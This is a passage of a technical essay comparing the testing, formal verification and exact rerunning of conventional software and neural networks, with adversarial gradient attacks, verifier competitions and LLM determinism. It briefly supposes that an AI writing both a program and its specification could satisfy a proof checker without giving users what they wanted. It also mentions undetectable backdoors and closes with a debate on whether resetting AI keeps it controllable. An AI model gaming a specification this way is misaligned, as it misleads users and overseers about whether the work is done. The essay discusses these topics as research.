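In 2026, software testers gained a much more powerful tool in language models that read source code, guess where a fault might be and write a test to check. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Of the 423, Claude Mythos Preview found 271 for a single release, while fuzzing and other older techniques found fewer than 40. One bug appeared only in web tables with more than 65,535 rows and had escaped fuzzers for years.

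Google had a similar experience with its Chrome browser. Two releases that followed an AI-driven search contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Across all software, the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI, because public records have no standard label for it, as Google's researchers note in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

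*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) offers the best direct comparison with fuzzing. It examines two tools that Google runs continuously on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Between April and September, the language-model tool BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Both tools found only 25 percent of the bugs. Further experiments suggested that this overlap could in principle reach about 60 percent, which still leaves many bugs that only one tool would catch. Groß recommends using both.

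These results weaken the case for networks on this point, because software testers, who once seemed to have no answer to gradient search, now have a good one that depends on source code. One of Mozilla's bugs let a less trusted part of the browser send an image for a more privileged part to decode. To see the problem, the model had to reason about how far each part should trust the other, which depends on what the designers intended. A network's weights don't record that intent. Language models can write test inputs for other networks, but this only tests those networks from the outside.

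When software engineers find a fault, they can also often prevent others of the same kind. After several reports of attacks that altered shared template objects, Mozilla froze those objects by default instead of fixing each case. Logs from the later 2026 search show many attempts at the same kind of attack, which the change blocked. Retraining a network on its failures does not guarantee correct behavior on a whole class of inputs.

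### Where gradients stop helping

A gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to a given input, so a search that follows it can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the behaviour better, even though a much worse failure exists further away. Restarting from many random points helps, but is unlikely to if the network misbehaves only on one rare combination of inputs and nothing in its behaviour elsewhere points to that combination. Gradients also cannot reveal the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, because computing a gradient is one of the tests that their theorem covers.

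Text raises a different difficulty, because the gradient may point to a value that matches no word. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient is well defined with respect to those numbers. But suppose a classifier of film reviews represents "good" by 1.0 and "fine" by 0.4. If the gradient points towards 0.9, there is no word at 0.9 to try. A tester can use the gradient to guess which replacement words are promising, but has to run the classifier on each one. The guess may be poor because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a word can change the numbers a lot.

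Testers cannot compute a gradient through a step that is not differentiable. A language model usually picks each word at random from probabilities it has calculated, and this choice has no gradient even though the probabilities do. Gradients are also lost when an agent searches the web, runs a program or reads a database. Testers can still estimate the effect of a change by running the whole system many times and comparing the outcomes, but this loses most of the efficiency that gradients offer. Gradient search therefore works best on a single network with continuous inputs, such as images, and worst on agents, whose failures may matter more.

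Gradients can also be misleading. In the toy classifier, suppose an engineer rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. Tiny input changes now usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows it doesn't move. The classifier looks robust, but it still rejects (0.4, 0.3, 0). A tester can avoid this problem by leaving out the rounding when calculating the gradient.

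Researchers have mistaken a failed gradient search for evidence that a network is robust, when in fact its gradients were missing or misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on such gradients, and its attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. Training can also create this false impression of robustness unintentionally. Madry and colleagues trained a network on images altered by a single large gradient step, and it classified 95.1 percent of such images correctly. When a search took several smaller steps instead, the network got none right. A warning sign is that a blind search finds failures where the gradient search finds none, since sound gradients should make failures easier to find.

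A gradient search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist, and fuzzing has the same limitation. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), some AFL++ runs on programs written by AI agents were still finding new paths after days of fuzzing.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the rules of an annual competition for network verification tools. If two tools disagree about whether a network meets a requirement, the one that reports a violation must supply the failing input, and the organisers settle the matter by running the network on it. One entrant, NNV, first tries a fixed number of inputs and starts on a proof only if none of them fails. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses gradients in the proof itself, to tighten the limits it computes on the network's output.

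## Proving properties of a network and of a program

Only a proof can rule out failures on every input a specification covers. In theory, it should be easier to prove properties of a network than of a program.

### Why a network looks easier

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that software verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can always determine in finite time whether a program is correct. If a tool could always tell whether a program will crash, someone could take any program that never crashes and add a deliberate crash as its last step. The tool's answer would show whether the original program ever finishes, because the new one crashes only if it reaches that step. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

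One pass through a network always finishes because it is a fixed list of arithmetic steps. The network also has no pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), whereas a tool that verifies C code has to make assumptions about how the program allocates, uses and frees memory.

Loops make proofs about software laborious to find, even when they exist. Proving something about a loop usually requires finding an invariant, a statement that stays true after each iteration. For a factorial program, the invariant might be that the running product equals k factorial after k iterations. Finding invariants for a large program can take experts years, whereas proving something about a single pass through a network doesn't require any.

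Many networks use only one nonlinear function, the ReLU, the max(0, z) of the earlier examples. Each ReLU is either "on", when it passes z through unchanged, or "off", when it outputs zero. Once we fix which ones are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and a standard method called linear programming can determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. Trying every combination of on and off settles the question. Networks that use exponentials, as language models do, are harder to handle over exact real numbers. But computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so even for these networks we could in principle try every input.

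This advantage is smaller than it sounds. Undecidability means that no single procedure works for all programs, but people can still prove particular programs correct, as Turing did for his factorial routine. Engineers who write safety-critical code often give every loop a fixed limit, which removes much of the difficulty.

A language model also needs a separate pass for every token, or fragment of text, that it writes, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. If the maker limits the length, the number of cases is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a requirement on a 500-token answer concerns 500 passes, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. Because the model usually picks tokens at random, the specification must state whether it covers every possible choice or only the likely ones.

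If length and numerical precision are unlimited, models of this type can simulate any computer program, so questions about their answers become undecidable too. An agent that keeps notes in files and runs code is in practice a conventional program with unbounded loops and a network inside it.

### The cost of an exact answer

Trying every combination of ReLUs being on or off takes far too long for all but the smallest networks, and probably no algorithm is fast in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer.

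A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in polynomial time. An NP problem is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The link to other hard problems is easy to see in a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which Edoardo Manino built to test network verifiers. It starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can detect a violation of this condition:

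ReLU(c − a − b)

This neuron outputs 1 when c is true and the other two are false, and 0 otherwise. The network's inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so each variable needs a detector for them, built from two more neurons. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input makes all of the detectors output zero exactly when the original conditions have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

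Some more precise results about how long verification takes relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Some of them argued that, for networks with few inputs, no method could do much better than one kind of brute-force search. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Those results lost their support, although some may still be true. NP-completeness still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation also does not provide a fast verifier, since a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still grow faster than every polynomial.

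NP-completeness describes the worst case. Programmers routinely solve 3-SAT problems with huge numbers of variables, because practical problems tend to have structure that a solver can exploit. The difficulty of verifying the networks people actually use therefore has to be measured by experiment.

### Bounding the output

Most verifiers avoid trying every combination by using bound propagation, which computes limits, layer by layer, that the network's values cannot exceed. Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

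h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The output y is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove this bound without using the fact that the network computes a distance.

The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows for h1 and h2 both being 1. That can't happen, since one of them is always zero.

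Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is smaller, then h1 is 0 and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Another way to tighten the bound is to keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. CROWN and related methods do this by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so

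h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

When we add these, the inputs cancel and y ≤ 1, with no need to split.

Straight lines are not always enough. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

The true maximum of y is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Tracking only the lowest and highest values gives an upper bound of 1. To use lines instead, we need an upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line for the second, because the second is subtracted. The upper line is again (x + 1)/2. The lower line can be α(x − 0.5) for any slope α from 0 to 1, since these lines never rise above the ReLU. The best choice, α = 1/4, gives y ≤ 0.75, which is still too loose. If we split at x = 0, both ReLUs are off in the negative half, so y is 0. In the positive half, the first ReLU is exactly x, and α = 1/2 gives y ≤ 0.5.

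The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It uses gradients to choose the slopes, splits the cases where the bounds are too loose, and drops each case as soon as its bound is good enough. Splitting and dropping cases in this way is called branch and bound. But every split can double the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has 300 neurons, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, the bounds show that many neurons are always on or always off for the inputs in question, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them.

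The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how it computes its output as well as on what the output is. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a tool, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network so that it behaves exactly as before but has more neurons whose state the bounds can't determine, which makes the same requirement harder to prove. How code is written also affects how hard it is to verify, but programmers can choose how to write it, whereas training usually optimises a network for accuracy and not for ease of verification.

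### What the competitions have proved

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, shows what these methods can do. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Each benchmark was a set of networks and requirements in shared file formats, and every tool ran on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it ran out of time. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

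The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, by proof or counterexample. The table shows how many cases it settled on six of the benchmarks. Some benchmarks had different test cases in the two years, so small changes mean little.

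| Networks | Parameters in each | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-grid prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
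| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu results are a success for network verification. When researchers introduced the benchmark, some of its cases took days and others never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled many of them in about two seconds each, without any hand-written proofs.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, with about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its cases. But 18 is a small number, and those cases range only from changes to a single pixel to tiny changes across the whole image. The people who chose the transformer cases deliberately made them hard by removing images that basic linear bounds could verify and images for which a gradient search found a failure. Transformers also multiply activations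 by one another, and straight lines bound these products less well than they bound a ReLU. The transformers in the competition were simplified to make them easier to verify, classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly, and are far smaller than the transformers used as language models.

The most common requirement is robustness to small changes in an input, which people can state without defining what the input shows. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish such requirements, which apply near particular examples, from those that cover every input and those based on what the numbers mean. Several benchmarks belong to this last group. One requires a network's estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life to stay within a plausible range. Another requires a quadrotor's controller to be stable within a given region. Networks that estimate how many database records match a query must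 give a larger estimate when the query covers more.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the worries people have about chatbots. One of them detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark takes many rephrasings of each sentence and uses the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The classifier must give the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes across the two classifiers and found counterexamples in the other 662. But most points in a box match no actual sentence, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type. A proof doesn't cover rephrasings that fall outside the box, or the larger model that produces the numbers.

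Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. It settled all but 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, but the training made the classifiers less accurate. For changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, the better of the two classifiers for small photographs was proved robust on 35 percent of images and classified only 57 percent of unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier did far better against attacks of that size, but withstanding attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than a proof.

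### Proofs about code that rounds its numbers

A verifier is a conventional program and can have bugs. In 2025 one benchmark consisted of 50 requirements that its makers had built to be false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. CORA wrongly reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT 12. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than the competition's winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The transformer benchmark is also a poor test for false proofs, because its makers had already removed the cases with easy counterexamples. The organisers would eventually like every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

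Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a network in use does its arithmetic with a limited number of digits. Manino and colleagues illustrate this with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as x grows. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, its result for 15 is 0.9375, but for an input about three millionths larger it is roughly 0.93749994. This tiny difference makes a mathematically correct proof wrong about the code that runs. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a requirement on one machine but not on another. One tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs on a set of 200 image cases. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, those found by other tools contradicted 19 of the 190.

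One remedy is to treat the network as ordinary code and use a software verifier that models the rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code in C, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11 percent of cases, a wrong one in 3 percent, and no verdict in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The simple structure of a network helps only tools designed for it, and most of those are fast because they ignore details of the code. PyRAT is a partial exception, since it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

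Software verifiers do much better on the programs they were built for. In their annual competition, SV-COMP, dozens of tools look for faults in tens of thousands of C programs, from small tests to device drivers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) describes the competition's fifteenth edition, which also covered Java and added 254 tasks in a new format. SV-COMP now includes neural network code too, because the organisers adopted the benchmark from the rounding study.

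Many SV-COMP tasks concern errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory. As with robustness, a tool can check for these errors without knowing what the program is for. But a proof that a program never misuses memory covers every input and rules out a class of security flaws, while a typical robustness proof covers only inputs very close to one photograph.

### What it costs to prove a program correct

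Proofs can establish far more than the absence of memory errors. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that the code meets a detailed specification whatever requests other programs make of it, assuming that the hardware and a small amount of unverified code work correctly. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, checked the whole proof. It ran to some 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods.

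Attempting a proof of this kind would have exposed the OpenBSD flaw. The verifier would have had to prove the programmer's comment that the last hole in the list was "not NULL", and the proof would have failed for the case where the code had just deleted the only hole.

Complete proofs take so much work that they have remained rare, and for most of the history of software they have made little difference to the programs people use. Verifying the 43 million lines of Linux at seL4's rate would take about 100,000 person-years, and Linux changes every day. Kernel developers can simplify their code to make the proof easier, as the seL4 team did, but a team that inherits a large old codebase may have to rewrite it first.

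### When AI writes the proofs

Language models may remove much of the work of writing proofs. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that they are well suited to this task because the proof assistant rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. People would then spend their effort on writing the specification.

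There is already some evidence for this. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, described how Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a small 7-billion-parameter model on 660 theorems from seL4's proof, and it proved about half. In each case people had already worked out what to prove, which was a large part of the original labour. Still, the models that produced October's machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are far stronger than the one Zhang and colleagues tested.

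The zlib theorem also shows why the specification matters. A program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, although it compresses nothing. A useful specification would also have to require the correct file format and perhaps some reduction in size. An AI that writes both the program and the specification could satisfy a proof assistant without giving the user what they wanted, so somebody still has to read the specification.

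Network verification has benefited from AI too. Two people built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, over about two months using Claude Code, a programming tool. It beat tools that research groups had developed for years, but it relies on much the same methods and settled fewer of the transformer cases than α,β-CROWN. Better programming makes a verifier faster, but the number of cases it has to check still multiplies.

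A proof about a program can follow the program's structure. Once someone has proved that a function returns a sorted list, the rest of the proof can use that fact without examining the function's code. An AI can prove such facts one at a time. Nobody has comparable statements about the layers of a large network, so a verifier usually has to bound the whole calculation from input to output. AI may eventually find useful intermediate statements in the network's weights, whereas a programmer can often supply them from the program's design.

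For most large systems that people know how to specify, it is now easier to prove properties of conventional software than of neural networks. Small networks with a handful of inputs are the exception. Their proofs are automatic, so a developer can run the verifier again after retraining, while a change to a program may require a person or an AI to repair the proof.

Engineers can sometimes prove the correctness of a short conventional program that checks a network's outputs, instead of proving the network itself correct. The power-grid networks in VNN-COMP, for example, predict how much each generator should produce, and the requirements are formulas for limits on power, voltage and the load on each line. A program could check every prediction against these formulas before anyone acts on it, and would have to fall back on a slower method whenever a prediction failed. This works because the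 limits are easy to write down, but there are no such formulas for a chatbot's answer to a medical question.

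## Exact and cheap reruns

When engineers can't prove that a system works correctly, they run it, watch for failures and look for the causes. This goes much faster if they can reproduce a failure at will. A trained network's weights don't change between runs, and one pass is a fixed list of arithmetic steps, so its failures should be easy to reproduce. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and some of this variation remains even when the provider turns off the deliberate randomness.

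### What counts as the same run

A language model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit. A piece of code called the sampler then uses the scores to pick a token, usually with the help of random numbers. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define determinism in terms of both. Their definition fixes a configuration, which comprises the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that could affect the values. It then considers two requests with the same prompt, whose samplers start in the same state. If ℓₜ stands for the logits at position t of the answer and yₜ for the chosen token, the system is deterministic when

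ℓₜ in run 1 = ℓₜ in run 2, and yₜ in run 1 = yₜ in run 2, for every position t that both runs reach.

The logits must match in every bit, whatever other requests the server is handling. One run may stop earlier than the other, so the definition applies only to the positions that both reach, and it doesn't guarantee that either will finish.

Fixing the random seed does not by itself make reruns exact. Suppose the sampler answers "yes" whenever its random number is below the probability of "yes", and the seed makes that number 0.6. If the model computes the probability as 0.6000001 on one run and 0.5999999 on the next, the answer changes even though the random number is the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats seeding and numerical reproducibility as separate problems with separate remedies. Image generators also have the numerical problem, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies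 no tested remedy for them.

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. Repeating one prompt exactly gives no information about what the model will do if someone adds a comma. Determinism also doesn't make a system correct. Qin and colleagues give the example of a useless server that meets the definition of determinism by returning all-zero logits and token number zero for every request.

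### Why the same question gets different answers

Setting the sampler's "temperature" to zero makes it always take the highest-scoring token, so random numbers no longer play any part. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation that remains to rounding, which can affect every addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The order of addition therefore matters:

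(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000
1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

Real computers keep more digits, but their totals can still depend on the order of addition. When Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

A GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models, works on many parts of a sum at once. Adding the parts in whatever order they finish would make the total vary from run to run, but the GPU programs that run a language model normally avoid this. Finishing order is therefore not usually why a model's outputs differ between runs, although it is a common explanation. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU can repeat one large multiplication a thousand times and get the same bits each time.

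The number of requests the server handles together does vary. Servers group requests into batches to save time, and the GPU program divides up each sum according to the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with two processing units and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, each unit adds two of the numbers and the GPU combines the results, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests come in together, both units are busy without splitting any of the sums, so one unit adds all four of the request's numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. If a is 1000, the others are each 4, and every addition is rounded to three significant digits, the request gets 1010 when it is alone and 1000 when it is in the batch of four.

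Other users' requests can change an answer by changing the size of the batch, though their text never enters the calculation. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server is still deterministic in a sense, since exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers. But a single user can't see or control the other requests, so the result looks random to them.

Rounding differences between two runs of the same request are usually too small to change which token scores highest. When they do, the changed token becomes part of the input for the next one, and the rest of the answer diverges. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost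 immediately.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The Lab then replaced the GPU programs with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

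### What the repair costs

The repaired programs are slower because they can't adapt to the workload. In a test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode and 55 seconds in its first deterministic version. An improved deterministic version took 42 seconds. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang, a popular open-source serving program, processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second in its deterministic mode. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74 percent for another server's batch-invariant mode.

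Servers can avoid much of this slowdown. LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, first generates tokens the fast way, which can give different results between runs, and then checks them. It periodically feeds a fixed number of recent tokens back through the model, always in a batch of the same shape, so that the additions happen in the same order. If the check produces a different token, the system replaces the original and discards everything after it. It checks only the requests that need exact repetition. When one request in eleven needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without determinism and 415 for SGLang, which slows down the whole batch even if only one request needs exact repetition.

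CORUN, Zhao and colleagues' system, processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to 256 places with dummy entries so that the batch shape stays constant while the model generates text. It was 15 to 324 percent faster than the batch-invariant mode it was compared with. But padding wastes computation when a server has few requests. With a single active request, CORUN was slower than the batch-invariant mode once it padded the batch beyond 64 places.

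The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into both the training and use of its largest model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two GPU programs for one of the hardest steps, one for a fully occupied chip and one for a partly idle chip. Both add numbers in the same order, and the company calls the overhead negligible. DeepSeek also made the backward pass deterministic, which helps its engineers find the numerical cause when training suddenly goes wrong.

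Large models are also harder to rerun exactly because they run on several GPUs at once. Each GPU computes part of a sum, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition even if the batch stays the same. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model in 12 set-ups, combining three batch sizes with one, two, four or eight GPUs. On a set of competition maths problems, the 12 set-ups gave 12 different answers to each problem. Batch-invariant programs reduced this to an average of about eight different answers per problem.

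Their remedy is to add the numbers in a fixed tree, first in pairs, then the sums of those pairs in pairs, and so on to the total. With two GPUs, each computes half of the tree, and with four, each computes a quarter, but the additions are the same. All 12 set-ups then gave the same answer. The full repair, including batch invariance, made the model 22 to 63 percent slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that exact repetition is an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit, which seems right for a fixed set of machines. Few of these systems guarantee bit-identical results after a change of hardware or software, and *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the shape of the calculation, guarantees them only within one deployment.

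### When "deterministic" modes differ

Qin and colleagues tested whether servers advertised as deterministic actually are. They varied the batch, the size of the pieces into which the server splits a long prompt, and whether the model writes a text token by token or reads the finished text in one go. They also varied whether the server reuses saved calculations from an earlier request that began the same way. They made 784 comparisons for each model and counted a match only if every bit of the logits agreed. vLLM is another widely used serving program, and FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative sets of GPU code for one step of the model.

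| Server and mode | Matches on Llama 3.1 8B | Matches on Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, normal | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Almost half of the comparisons are between reading and writing, so these totals don't measure how often a user would see a difference. Even so, three of the four deterministic modes were perfect on Llama, while all four failed on Gemma in every category.

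Qin and colleagues traced some of the Gemma failures to a shortcut in FlashAttention 3. Some Gemma layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text. FlashAttention 3 checks the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it must enforce that limit, and the result also changes how it divides up the sums. One user's long document can therefore change the arithmetic for everyone else in the batch. Qin and colleagues don't necessarily consider this a bug, since the modes may never have been meant to cover such cases. But an engineer who tested only Llama would not have found it.

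Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a server they formally verified to prevent such surprises. They proved that every saved calculation it reuses equals what the model would compute from the same text without reuse, and that each request's logits depend only on that request's text. A second tool proved that the GPU code performs the same operations in the same order regardless of the batch. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the normal modes and SGLang's deterministic modes.

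These are proofs about conventional software. The main one covers queues, memory and saved data, and treats the network's arithmetic as unknown functions, so it would also hold for a network with random weights. It took about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of code. That is much less proof per line of code than seL4 needed, but determinism is a far weaker requirement than full correctness. The guarantee assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. It covers only a single GPU and excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks.

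### What exact reruns are good for

Anyone who has the weights of a model small enough to run on one machine can avoid most of these problems by running one request at a time. This is far too slow for a public service but often practical for an investigator with a few thousand prompts. The rerun may still differ from what the user saw, because the original request shared a busy server with others. To guarantee a match, the company would have had to run the original request deterministically, and nobody knows in advance which requests will go wrong.

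If the company saved the bad answer, an investigator can instead feed it back to the model and examine the activations behind each token. These activations usually differ from the originals only by rounding, which is close enough for most purposes. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception. Zhang and colleagues point out that in these models a tiny difference can send a token to a different sub-network.

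Exact reruns are most useful for experiments that change one thing at a time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer, and an investigator deletes one sentence from the prompt and gets a safe answer. If the system is deterministic, the deletion must have caused the change. Otherwise, the investigator has to run both prompts many times to be sure.

However, the deletion may have mattered only by accident. When two tokens have almost equal scores, any edit, even an extra space, can change which one is chosen, so the investigator may wrongly attribute the change to the deleted sentence's meaning. Determinism makes this mistake easier because it hides how close the scores were. In the Feynman test, the repaired server gave the same answer 1,000 times, whereas runs on the unrepaired server had shown that another was nearly as likely at that point. The logits also show how close the scores were,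 so an investigator should check them before drawing conclusions from a single pair of runs.

Researchers can also reset a network after each experiment, and Pope and Belrose base their contrast with psychology on this. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they add that a reset prevents the AI from adapting to what the researchers do. To reset a language model, a researcher only has to open a new conversation.

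Programmers can do the same by restoring a saved copy of a whole machine, and a simple program runs the same way each time without special effort. Programs that run many tasks at once are harder to repeat, but tools can log the unpredictable events in a run and replay it exactly. A network's output depends on few things, so there is less to save. That makes reruns more convenient, but it doesn't let engineers do anything they couldn't already do with a program.

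### Systems that learn as they work

Byrnes objects that the argument about resets applies to today's language models but not to the AI he expects to matter most. He expects future systems to learn continually, as people do, changing their weights as they work. Once such a system has done anything, even read the morning newspaper, it is no longer the system that researchers tested, so he considers their earlier results "invalid (or at least, open to question)".

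In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose replied that researchers can include the learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments, observing the results, and restoring an earlier state whenever they like. She granted that such learning is less stable, but said the instability would also make the AI less capable. She would worry only if someone showed that the instability damages safety more than ability, and in ways that testing would miss.

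Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought Byrnes had overstated the problem. He argued that if someone had studied him for a year, with full access to his mind and the power to reset his memory, his reading one newspaper would not make their findings worthless. Byrnes agreed, but said a better comparison was how a person's values change over years. He expects companies to want generalist AIs that learn whatever each job requires, as a start-up founder must. There would be too many jobs and combinations of skills to test a finished specialist for each.

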